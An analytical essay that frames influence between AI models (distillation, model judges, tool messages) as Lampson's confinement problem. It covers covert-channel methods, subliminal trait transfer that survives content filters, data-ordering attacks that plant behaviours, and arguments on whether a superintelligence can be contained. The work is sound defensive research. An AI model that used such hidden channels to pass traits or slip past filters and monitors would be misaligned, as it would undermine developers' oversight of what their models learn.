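# Influence between AI models as a covert channel problem

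## Models that influence other models, and the confinement problem

AI models influence one another when the output of one becomes training data for another, or text that another reads while it runs. Developers arrange most of this deliberately, since a strong model writes answers and grades work far more cheaply than people do. But an output can carry information beyond its visible meaning, and a developer who feeds it to a second model passes that information on too. Computer security researchers have long studied a similar problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program on private data so that it cannot pass information to anyone but its caller. He called this the confinement problem, a name security researchers still use, and they call the paths by which information escapes covert channels.

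### Tokens, logits and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it has a fixed vocabulary of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, gives a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. For any stretch of text the model computes one score for every token that could come next. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities: if $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

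$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so that each token gets a number between 0 and 1 and all the numbers add up to 1. The program that runs the model then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Logits contain more information than the token drawn from them. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a sentence whose next word should be "Berlin". A good model gives "Berlin" most of the probability, "Bonn" much less, and "Paris" less still. Someone reading the finished text sees only "Berlin", while someone with the logits also sees a score for every other token in the vocabulary, including that "Bonn" came second and by how much.

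Training starts with pretraining. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers begin with random weights (the numbers that determine what the model computes) and adjust them over a vast body of documents, so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text but is not yet much good at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base model Llama 3.1 405B was given an unfinished sentence about who was the American president in 2006. It added the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar.

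Fine-tuning is further training that turns a base model into a more useful one. Developers either train the model on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and the weights are adjusted to make better answers more likely. The examples and scores used to come from people, but now they often come from other models.

### The routes from one model to another

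A model's output can reach another model as text or logits to train on, as an evaluation of its work, or as a message it reads while running. When the influence passes through training, the first model is the teacher and the second is the student. The broader terms "sender" and "receiver" also cover influence between running models, and neither term implies intent.

Training on text is the simplest arrangement. Developers put questions to the teacher, keep the answers they like, and fine-tune the student to reproduce them token by token. If $x$ is the question and $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the teacher's answer, the training minimises

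$$-\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

which is small when the student finds the teacher's tokens likely. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples with which they trained a model of Alibaba's further. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, which AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried. Reuters found that the practice, called distillation, had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China.

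Models can be trained on so much text from other models that a channel carrying very little information per token may still carry a lot in total. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and US government agencies spoke of billions of tokens in September 2026, according to CyberScoop. Both accusers have an interest in the matter, but nobody disputes that distillation is common. Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique, and Anthropic notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. By Lambert's figures, a well-known public training set from 2023 held about 10 million tokens of model-written text, and one from 2025 held about 10 billion.

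Where developers can see the teacher's logits, they can train the student to match the whole distribution at each position. Writing $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p$ for the student's and $v$ for a token of the vocabulary, they minimise

$$-\sum_t \sum_v q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) contains a short derivation that links this to training on text: put the single token that the teacher drew in place of the sum over the vocabulary, and the formula for fine-tuning comes out. So fine-tuning on a teacher's text is distillation too, from a sample of the distribution.

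*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many companies that sell access to a closed model do not expose its logits, so outsiders mostly have to work from sampled text. A company can use the full logits of its own models. DeepSeek's engineers trained more than ten specialist models, in mathematics, coding and other fields, and distilled them all into one student. They used the full logits because estimates from single tokens were noisy and made training unstable. The student writes the text and the teachers supply only their probabilities for each token of it, so an inspector who searched that text for the teachers' influence would be reading the student's own writing.

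Verdicts contain even less that a person can read. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that Lambert describes, a model receives a question, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that better fits the principle. Developers then use many of these picks in place of human judgments, usually to train a reward model, which scores the student's answers during reinforcement learning. In a newer variant, a model writes a checklist for each question and a judging model marks answers against it. Developers use model verdicts partly because they are cheaper. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a model's costs less than a cent.

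When a model judges which of two answers is better, each choice carries only one bit, but a consistent bias does not average out over a hundred thousand comparisons. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while model-made preference data have low noise and high bias, with unintended effects that show up systematically in the data. For example, language models tend to favor answers they wrote themselves.

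A running model can influence another without any training, because its messages are added to the receiver's context, the text the receiver can read at one time. Tool use works the same way. The model writes a structured request, and a surrounding program carries it out and appends the result to the context. The result may be a sum, a search page or text that another model wrote. The receiver's weights don't change, so the influence lasts only while that text, or whatever the receiver wrote after reading it, remains in its context. This can be a long time. When DeepSeek-V4 uses tools, it keeps its entire reasoning history from turn to turn, in a context of up to a million tokens.

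### Lampson's customer, service and owner

Lampson, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, was writing about a computer that several parties share. One program, the customer, calls another, the service, and gives it data to work on. The service has a different owner and may be a trade secret. Protection systems of the time could already stop the service from touching files that the customer had not opened to it, but they could not stop it from passing on the data it was given. Lampson saw that such a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that computes wrongly leaves wrong results that the customer can use as evidence.

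Lampson's best-known example is the bill. The service's owner has to receive a copy, so nobody can forbid the service to send one. Suppose a service that prepares tax returns charges about forty dollars and can set the cents as it likes. Its choice among a hundred amounts can carry just over six bits, which is enough to report the customer's income bracket, while the customer reading the bill sees only a price. Lampson thought that strict rules on the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that cutting it to zero would take much more.

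The bill is one of seven leaks, which he numbered from 0 to 6:

| No. | Leak | Lampson's class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The service remembers the data and hands them over when its owner next calls it | Outside the three classes |
| 1 | It writes them to a permanent file in the owner's directory | Storage |
| 2 | It writes them to a temporary file, which the owner reads before it disappears | Storage |
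| 3 | It sends a message to a process that the owner controls | Storage |
| 4 | It encodes them in the bill, or in the computing time used if the owner pays for that | Legitimate |
| 5 | It signals through the locks on shared files | Storage |
| 6 | It signals through its effect on the speed of the whole system | Covert |

The file locks are the cleverest of these. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open. The service opens a file to send a 1 and closes it to send a 0, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file and checking for an error. The programs use two more files as clocks, to signal that a bit is ready and that it has arrived. The service needs only permission to read files that its owner can write.

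The service can signal through the system's speed by varying how much it computes and reads from disk, while a program running at the same time measures the changes in speed. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson noted that a suitable code will get the message through reliably as long as the service has any effect on the speed.

He sorted the leaks into three classes. Storage channels use state kept by the operating system that the service can change and an outside program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is allowed to send, such as the bill. He used "covert channels" only for the remaining leaks, which are effects such as system load that nobody meant to carry information. He dealt with memory separately, by requiring that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next.

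### How the terms changed

The narrow sense of "covert channel" did not last. In the survey *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen (1999) reports that the field had come to call both storage channels and timing channels covert. In a storage channel the receiver reads a changed value, and in a timing channel it reads the time at which something happens. The two kinds are hard to distinguish, and Millen jokes that nobody can tell them apart. Specialists could not agree, for example, on how to classify a channel that worked through the position of a disk's arm.

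Later research on what Lampson called legitimate channels used the name "information hiding." Two programs that use a covert channel are not allowed to communicate, but do so through something they share. In information hiding, the parties may communicate, but a censor restricts the subject, so they hide forbidden content in a permitted message. In Millen's standard example, the two lowest-order bits of every pixel in a picture spell out a secret, since no viewer would notice the change. Lampson's older term suits the outputs of AI models better because it makes clear that the output is supposed to be there.

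The term "subliminal channel" comes from cryptography. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a sender who has two ciphertexts for the same message. A third party can decrypt either one and find nothing wrong, while the intended receiver learns an extra bit from which one was sent. Simmons called the channel subliminal because it is in plain view yet can be as hard to detect as the underlying cipher is to break.

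Subliminal learning is a much newer term with a different meaning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait, such as a fondness for cats, from data unrelated to it, such as strings of numbers. Simmons's sender chooses what to send, and his receiver needs the keys to read it. In subliminal learning, no one has to compose a message, and the student acquires the trait through changes to its weights during training, without decoding anything.

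### A model's output as the bill

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies the roles in Lampson's confinement problem to AI agents, with learnt programs as the service and the owner. The same roles can be applied to training. The service corresponds to an untrusted model, one whose good behaviour the system's designers cannot assume. The bill corresponds to the model's answers, logits, verdicts and messages, since a model that may send nothing is useless. The owner corresponds to whatever reads these outputs, either a student or a running model.

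The confinement problem fits influence between models imperfectly. Lampson worried that a service would leak its customer's secrets, whereas a developer who trains a model on a teacher's output has more reason to worry about what the model picks up, which need not be a secret or even a message. In Lampson's example, the service's owner also has to know the code to read the leaked information, but training can change a student model without any code. Finally, a customer can block leaks through the bill by working out the correct amount from published prices and refusing to pay any other. Nobody can check a teacher's answer to a hard question this way, because they would need to know the right tokens already, and then they would have no reason to ask.

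These differences mostly make the problem look worse for models than it was in Lampson's case, though how much worse depends on quantities that someone has to measure. A bill has a few free digits, while a training set may have billions of tokens, and in most positions the teacher could have written something else without changing the meaning. What would change for the people who build and isolate such systems if they treated a model's output as Lampson treated the bill?

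## Finding the channels in a model pipeline

To treat a model's output as Lampson treated the bill, an analyst first lists every path by which one model can affect another. Computer security has two well-developed tools for this. Noninterference is a strict definition of having no such path, and the shared resource matrix is a table analysts use to find the paths that exist. Both need adjusting before they fit a pipeline of models.

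### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines security by what an observer can see. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. The paper treats the computer as a state machine, in which inputs change an internal state and that state determines what each user sees.

The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), a US government manual whose main author was Virgil Gligor, puts the definition in a simple form. Let X and Y be two users, and let $w$ be a sequence of inputs from everybody, ending with an input from Y. Write $Y(w)$ for the output that Y receives in reply to that last input, and $w/X$ for the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. Then X does not interfere with Y if

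$$Y(w) = Y(w/X)$$

for every sequence $w$ that ends with an input from Y. In other words, Y can never tell whether X has used the machine at all, so a channel from X to Y has a capacity of zero.

The definition has to cover the machine's whole history because an effect can be delayed. If the machine passed each of X's inputs on to Y ten steps late, someone who checked only Y's next output would find nothing wrong. Nobody can check every possible history, but the unwinding theorem, which Goguen and Meseguer proved later, makes this unnecessary. Two states are equivalent for Y if they give Y the same outputs now and after any further inputs. X does not interfere with Y exactly when each of X's inputs takes every state to one that is equivalent to it for Y, so an analyst can check X's inputs one at a time.

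Let X be a teacher and Y a developer who questions the student after training. If we delete everything the teacher wrote, the student learns nothing from the teacher and answers differently. So the teacher interferes, which is the purpose of distillation. Noninterference in its original form therefore doesn't distinguish a harmless teacher from a harmful one.

Later researchers loosened the definition to allow for permitted flows. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for AI agents, uses a version in which an adversary chooses some untrusted text and an evaluator checks whether a protected property of the agent's output still holds, apart from leaks that the rules allow. A similar test works for training. The experimenter keeps the task the same, changes only a trait of the teacher, and checks whether the student changes. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) made this kind of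 comparison between teachers with a favorite animal and control teachers that answered the same prompts. Such experiments can detect interference but cannot rule it out, because the definition covers every sequence and an experimenter tries only some.

### The shared resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) gives a procedure for finding channels that works even from a plain-English description of a system. The analyst draws a table with a column for each operation the system offers and a row for each attribute of a shared resource, such as a file's size or whether it is locked. The analyst writes R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies one. Only a row with both letters can be a storage channel, because the sender has to change the attribute and the receiver has to detect the change.

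An operation can also read a resource indirectly. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation reads the password file and then changes a record of who is active. Another operation reads that record but never reads the password file directly. Because what it reads may depend on the file's contents, the analyst adds an R for the password file to the second operation's column. The analyst repeats this until no new entries appear, which gives what Kemmerer calls the transitive closure of the matrix.

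The analyst then sorts the results. An entry is harmless if the two processes may communicate legally anyway, if the receiver can learn nothing useful, or if sender and receiver are the same process. Everything else is a potential channel. To show that a potential storage channel is real, the analyst has to describe a way of using it that meets four conditions:

- Sender and receiver both have access to the attribute.
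- The sender can make it change.
- The receiver can detect the change.
- Something starts the communication and keeps the two in step.

Kemmerer tried the method on a toy system with eight file operations. Two attributes remained as potential storage channels: whether a file is locked and which processes have it open.

Sorting matters because methods that trace every possible flow produce many false alarms. The National Computer Security Center reports that running an automated flow tool on SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, left analysts with 68 suspicious flows, of which 14 caused covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 flows as illegal in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false alarms. Goguen and Meseguer complained that taking the closure leaves the analyst with many cases that can never occur, and offered noninterference as a way to avoid them. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues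 (1987) applied both methods to the design of another Honeywell system and compared their strengths and weaknesses.

### A matrix for a teacher and a student

Suppose a developer wants to train a student model on a teacher model's answers but worries that the teacher has an unwanted trait. The teacher answers a fixed list of questions. A content filter deletes any answer that mentions the trait. A judging model scores the remaining answers and sorts them from best to worst. The student trains on the answers, the teacher's logits and the scores. The developer then evaluates the student with test questions. The teacher, judge and student all started from the same base model.

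The matrix below is an illustration, and a real pipeline would need more rows. Scores and the student's weights have rows because grading and training write to them. A lowercase r marks an indirect read that the closure adds.

| Attribute | Generate | Filter | Grade | Train | Evaluate | After the content filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | M | R, M | R | R | r | Open mentions go, other choices of words stay |
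| Length | M | M | R | R | r | Stays |
| Order | | | M | R | r | Stays |
| Refusals | M | M | R | R | r | Stay |
| Logits | M | M | | R | r | Stay for every answer kept |
| Scores | | | M | R | r | Arise after filtering |
| Starting weights | R | r | R | R | r | Unaffected |
| Student's weights | | | | R, M | R | Hold the result |

The evaluation directly reads only the student's weights. But training read everything else before changing those weights, so the closure adds an r to each of the other seven rows. A test answer may therefore depend on any of them.

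The filter checks only an answer's wording. It has an M in other rows because deleting an answer also deletes its length and logits. Anything the teacher put in the length or logits therefore reaches the student if the wording passes the filter.

Filtering a teacher model's output still leaves many traces of its traits, even in the wording. Kim and Choi told teachers to love an animal or feel an emotion, had them continue lists of numbers, symbols or code, and banned the character each teacher overused. The teachers then overused another character in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, while neutral teachers never did. When all digits were banned, a teacher told to love snails wrote "Snail" in its list of numbers, and when the name was banned too, it wrote "snai". However, a trace that survives in the data doesn't necessarily reach the student. The widest ban left 81% of the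 difference between two teachers' character frequencies but cut the measured transfer to a quarter.

Message size and the order of events are standard entries in covert channel analysis, and UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) still teaches them as such. The matrix shows only that a channel through message size is possible, but there is evidence from training that order can affect a model. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order in which a model received its training data, which was enough to stop it from learning or to plant behaviors the attacker had chosen.

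Refusals resemble an old Unix channel described in Gligor's 1993 guide. Unix will not delete a directory that isn't empty, so a user who tries to delete one learns from the error message whether a more secret program has put a file there. The program can send one bit per attempt this way. A teacher model that declined every question about one political party could similarly pass on a bias, though no single refusal would look odd. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for the long-term memory of AI agents, closes a path of this type. The agent gets the same reply whether the untrusted memory held nothing useful or the model reading it failed, so it cannot learn anything from a failure.

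The judge is a second sender because it produces the scores. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) showed that a biased judge can pass traits to a neutral student through its choices between answers, at one bit per example. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge had a favorite animal and the student wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The scores still passed the trait to the student, even though any list that named the animal got the lowest score. The filter could also be a sender if it is an untrusted model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) mentions a method for finding subsets of harmless datasets that pass on a trait, so choosing which examples to keep can influence the student.

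That leaves the starting weights, which no operation modifies, so Kemmerer's procedure would drop their row. But *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that hidden traits pass much more weakly between different models than within one. The starting weights work a bit like a shared codebook, which carries no message itself but affects whether a message gets through. The matrix has no symbol for this effect, so an analyst who relied on the matrix alone would miss it.

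### Secrecy and integrity

Security researchers distinguish secrecy, which Lampson's customer wanted, from integrity, which a student needs and which means protection against improper changes. Biba's model, which MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) set out for the US Air Force, gives every program and file an integrity level. Under its best-known policy, which reverses the usual secrecy rules, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, calls these rules no-read-down and no-write-up.

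Training on an untrusted teacher's answers is reading down, so this policy would forbid it. Biba also described a more permissive policy, the low-water mark. A program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to the lowest level it has read, and it can't then modify anything above that level. Under this policy a student would be only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy teacher, however few of the examples came from that teacher. Biba thought the policy awkward in practice because only reinitializing a program can restore its level. For a model this would mean going back to the weights from before the training.

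Covert channels matter for integrity as well as secrecy. In Gligor's example, a program that prints checks contains a Trojan horse, which is hidden malicious code. An untrusted user signals the Trojan horse through a covert channel and so influences which checks the program prints. Here the protected program receives the signals instead of sending them, but an analyst can find the channel with the same methods. *PerMIT* also uses noninterference to define integrity, so the same definition applies to both purposes.

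One of Kemmerer's labels doesn't work for model pipelines. It sets a channel aside if the receiver can learn nothing useful from it, which makes sense for protecting secrets because a spy gains nothing from gibberish. But a student model can change by training on data that no person could interpret, so an analyst who wants to protect the student cannot rule out a path just because its contents look meaningless.

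### A receiver that only trains

Kemmerer writes that using a storage or timing channel "requires collusion" between sender and receiver. Millen says covert channels are hard to exploit partly because the attacker needs a cooperating receiver that runs at the same time as the sender. A student model can act as the receiver without any such agreement, because its training algorithm adjusts the weights to fit whatever regularities the data contain, including ones that neither the teacher nor the developer has detected.

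Kemmerer's first three conditions still make sense here, because the teacher changes some attribute of its output and training responds to it. The pipeline itself meets the fourth condition by delivering the examples to the student in order. The list of potential channels therefore carries over, and the analyst can no longer shorten it with the common argument that a channel has no receiver.

The lack of cooperation may also limit how much influence gets through. Classical estimates of capacity assume that sender and receiver have agreed on the best possible code. A student with no code may take in far less than the data could carry, as happened with Kim and Choi's widest ban. A classical estimate can still serve as an upper limit on the influence.

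### A network without a specification

To prove noninterference, an analyst needs a description of the system's states and of how each input changes them. This is hard to produce even for an operating system. The National Computer Security Center compared a matrix filled in from the manuals for a version of Unix with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and about a third for another.

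Finding channels is harder in a trained network, because its developers have all the weights but no document that describes what each weight is for or what the network will do with a given input.

Under Kemmerer's cautious rule, when a specification leaves an operation's result open, the analyst assumes that the operation may have read every attribute and puts an R in every row. The same assumption seems right for anything in a model's context. As *AgentSecBench* notes, a prompt may label text as trusted or untrusted, but the model computes its next token from both. Even if a developer tells a judge to ignore an answer's length, the R for length should stay in the matrix.

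The software around the models does have a specification, so a developer can check that the training program never loads the teacher's logits, or that nothing from one teacher ends up in a particular dataset. These conclusions are as sound for a model pipeline as for any other software. But the analyst can't rule out an influence by assuming that a model will ignore something it has read.

### When the permitted output is the channel

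The comparison is weakest for the teacher's answers. Kemmerer ignores channels between processes that may communicate directly, because they don't need a covert one. The teacher is allowed to write to the student, so an analyst who followed Kemmerer's rules strictly would mark the wording of the answers as a legal channel and examine it no further, even though it is the main way the teacher influences the student. Goguen and Meseguer also excluded what an observer can infer from information he is authorized to have.

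Applying the methods here means separating the content that the developer asked for from the teacher's choice of how to express it. Noninterference would then require that two teachers that give the same content in different words produce students that behave alike. This definition is reasonable, but nobody can check it in general, because nobody can say exactly where the content ends and the choice of wording begins in open-ended text. A list of forbidden words is no substitute, since *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that "filtering the token did not filter the preference."

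A developer can still use the rest of the matrix to find paths to close. Shuffling the examples removes the judge's influence on their order, training on text alone removes the logits, and using a trusted judge closes the path through the scores. An analyst can verify that each of these paths is closed. The path through the wording of the teacher's answers has to stay open, because the developer needs those answers for training.

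## Why confinement is considered unsolvable

Lampson proposed four rules for confining a program, one of which covers outputs the customer cannot forbid, such as the bill. He believed a system could follow these rules. The view that confinement is unsolvable came later and is based on arguments he did not make.

### Lampson's four rules

Lampson's simplest rule for confining a program that keeps no memory between calls is total isolation, which means the program may not call any other program. This would stop every leak, but it is impractical because a request to the operating system also counts as a call. Some of these calls happen without the program asking for them, such as when the operating system switches the processor to another program.

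Transitivity relaxes this rule. A confined program may call other programs, but any that the customer doesn't trust must be confined too. The operating system itself can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

Masking deals with the outputs that remain. The customer must be able to specify everything the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Lampson admitted that this sounds absurd for a bill, but pointed out that industrial purchase orders already work this way. The last rule, enforcement, requires the operating system to hold the program to what the customer specified. The operating system might slow the program down or make unnecessary disk requests, so that the load on the system reveals only what the customer chose.

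Lampson thought that someone could write a trustworthy operating system. He called the number of channels "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", so the designer had to list and block each one. But he doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and for the sake of argument he treated his own examples as a complete list.

The later pessimism is based on three claims that people often conflate. The first is that no general procedure can decide whether a program leaks information. The second is that preventing all leakage is impractical when programs share a machine. The third is that any output that depends on a hidden state can carry information about that state.

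### No procedure can judge every program

The argument about deciding whether a program leaks comes from computability theory. Suppose that someone had a procedure $D$ that could take any program and always say correctly whether it leaks a secret. Now take any program $M$ and any input $x$, and write a new program $P$ that does two things:

1. It runs $M$ on $x$ without showing anyone the result.
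2. If $M$ finishes, it sends the first bit of the secret to an outsider.

$P$ leaks exactly when $M$ finishes on $x$. Applying $D$ to $P$ would therefore tell us whether $M$ finishes on $x$. This question is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer it for every program and input, so $D$ cannot exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the same construction to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. Their program runs $M$ and harms people only if $M$ halts, so anyone who could always tell whether a program is harmful could also solve the halting problem. They concluded that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because it would require a test that no one can build.

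This conclusion is too strong. The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. It also allows a cautious procedure that rejects any program it cannot show to be safe, which would reject some harmless programs but never pass a leaky one. Kemmerer's rule for incomplete specifications is similarly cautious, because the analyst assumes that an operation may have read everything.

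Confinement doesn't require anyone to decide which programs leak. Lampson wanted to confine arbitrary programs, and he described confinement as a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program. If the constraint works, any attempt to leak fails.

For a language model, the main obstacle is the number of possible prompts rather than the theorem. A model that writes at most a fixed number of tokens always finishes, so in principle someone could test it on every possible prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ prompts of just ten tokens. Better methods of analysis might reduce the size of this task. The theorem matters more once a model writes and runs programs, since those programs can be anything.

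### The price of sharing a machine

Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975). He thought designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that time was much harder. Programs on the same machine slow one another down, and every program can find some way to measure how long things take. *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013) explains that Lipner's remedy was to give each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. A given computation would then always appear to take the same amount of time, whatever the other programs did.

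This remedy has two problems. The people using the programs have their own sense of time, which the operating system can't control. The remedy also hurts performance. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote Lipner's verdict that closing the covert channel seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". According to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, he added that closing the channel may well be impossible where programs share physical resources.

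A recollection on Multicians, a site about the early time-sharing system Multics, describes how blocking a covert channel wastes processor time. To stop a secret program from signaling through its demand for the processor, the scheduler would have had to reserve time slots for secret work. When there was no secret work to do, the processor would have had to sit idle in those slots, because giving the time to other programs would have revealed that the slots were unused.

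Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argued that reliability suffers as well as speed. They worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory on multilevel systems, which hold secret and less secret data on one system. A "high" program, which handles secrets, must not send information to a "low" one. In their example of a payroll, low programs keep the staff records and the hours worked, while a high program knows the rates of pay. Each payment takes four steps:

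1. The staff program asks the pay program to work out the pay.
2. The pay program reads the hours worked.
3. The pay program reports that it is done.
4. The staff program has the hours reset to zero.

The report in step 3 goes from high to low. It contains only the word "done", but the pay program can vary when it sends the report, which makes it a timing channel. The staff program still needs the report, since otherwise it might reset the hours before the pay program has read them.

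Other researchers had proposed a solution without a covert channel. A filter answers the staff program at once with an empty message and blocks whatever the pay program sends back. The system keeps old versions of the hours, so the pay program can still read the right figure if it runs late. Moskowitz and Kang found this unreliable. Storage is limited, so the system must eventually delete old versions, and it has no way to check whether the pay program has read them. If the request gets lost, the staff program gets no warning and resets the hours anyway.

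They also calculated what it costs to blur such a signal. In a second example, a database keeps copies of the same record at several levels, and a low user can update the record only if every other user agrees. A high user can therefore send a 1 by vetoing the update and a 0 by agreeing to it. To add noise, the system could make each user veto at random with probability $p$. If there are $n$ users besides these two, the low user needs on average

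$$E(\tau) = \frac{1}{(1-p)^{n+2}}$$

attempts to get an honest update through. With $n = 13$ and $p = 0.1$ that is about five attempts, and with $p = 0.3$ it is about 211. Even then, a 0 from the high user still gets through about once in a hundred tries, so the channel isn't closed. The leak disappears completely only when $p$ reaches 1, and then nobody can update anything.

Moskowitz and Kang concluded that designers can never totally eliminate covert channels from practical high-assurance systems. This is a judgment about what users will tolerate, not a theorem. The payroll filter does close its channel, but it sometimes loses a request.

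### Outputs that depend on a hidden state

The remaining claim doesn't depend on cost or on anyone's ability to analyze programs. Suppose a program has a hidden state $S$, such as a secret it has read, and that it answers a fixed question with an output $Y$. If two hidden states lead to different outputs, or to the same outputs with different probabilities, someone who sees $Y$ can learn something about which state the program was in. The output carries no information about $S$ only if

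$$P(Y = y \mid S = s) = P(Y = y)$$

for every output $y$ and every hidden state $s$ that can occur. This is noninterference again, now between the hidden state and the reader of the output. No engineering can get around it, because it follows from what it means to carry information. But the claim is also weaker than it may sound, since it doesn't say how much the output carries or whether anyone can use it.

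Even researchers who believed in systems without covert channels accepted this limit. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) considered downgrading, in which someone releases a document at a lower level of secrecy than the system assigned it. A Trojan horse could hide other secrets in the document. They concluded that no design can both automate downgrading and avoid every covert channel, and recommended that a person carry out some critical step.

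In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) also considered it impossible to prevent covert channels in cloud computing, where customers run their own virtual machines on shared hardware and these machines can communicate with the outside world. They tried only to stop side channels, through which a program accidentally leaks secrets.

### Designs and proofs without leaks

Proctor and Neumann disagreed that covert channels were inevitable in everything else. They traced most of them to dynamic allocation, in which the system gives out processor time, memory or disk space according to current demand. A high program can then signal by asking for a lot or a little. They described three alternatives:

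- With static allocation, each level gets a fixed share and the system wastes whatever a level doesn't use.
- With delayed allocation, a high level may borrow what a lower one isn't using. The lower level can always take it back, and it waits equally long whether the resource was free or on loan, so it can't tell the difference.
- With manual allocation, operators change the shares using only information that no untrusted program can influence.

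They doubted that any practical general-purpose processor serving several levels could follow these rules throughout. Their design therefore gave each level its own processors and connected them through specially built disk drives, which let processors at higher levels read data from lower ones. They thought this might cost little because processors had become so cheap.

The design still gave up several useful functions. A low program couldn't reliably send data to a high one, which Moskowitz and Kang's payroll needs. Proctor and Neumann also admitted they weren't certain anyone could build the disk drives without covert channels, since nobody had tried. According to Millen, nobody ever built the system, and he joked that no sponsor wanted to give up "the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done". The design offers answers to the usual reasons for covert channels, but without a prototype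 it doesn't show that they work.

Stronger evidence comes from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs can do. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that its 8,830 lines of C code enforce a form of noninterference between separate partitions. They assumed that all the programs in the partitions are malicious, work together and know the code of the whole system. The proof doesn't require anyone to examine those programs, so it holds even though no procedure can judge them all.

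The proof also partly answers Lampson's doubt about finding every channel. Murray and colleagues showed that no channels can exist in their mathematical model of the machine, rather than trying to list them all. While working on the proof, they found some channels that surprised people who had worked with seL4 for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object once the last permission to use it is gone, so a program that gives up its own permission might be able to tell whether a program in another partition still holds one. They closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of every such permission in a place that no program can reach.

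The proof took about 51 person-months, on top of some 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the kernel works correctly. It also requires that each partition get a fixed time slice, that programs check devices for input instead of receiving interrupts, and that nobody remove a communication link between partitions once the system is running.

The proof holds only if its assumptions do. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists among these assumptions that the hardware behaves as the model predicts, that several hundred lines of assembly code and the code that starts the system are correct, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. It also states that the proof covers storage channels in the kernel but not timing channels, and that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute". *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the firm Proofcraft has since completed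 the proof for 64-bit Arm processors under the same assumptions.

Timing channels are harder to close because they often use parts of the processor that programs can't see directly. One such part is the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The receiver fills the cache with its own data and waits while the sender runs. Then it reads its data again and measures how long each part takes to fetch. The parts that the sender has displaced take longer.

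Ge and colleagues proposed to stop this with "time protection". The operating system divides a resource such as a large cache between partitions, and resets any resource they take turns using. A reset takes longer when there is more changed data to write back, so the system always waits for the longest time a reset could take. Each partition also gets its own copy of the kernel, because shared kernel code can leave traces in a cache.

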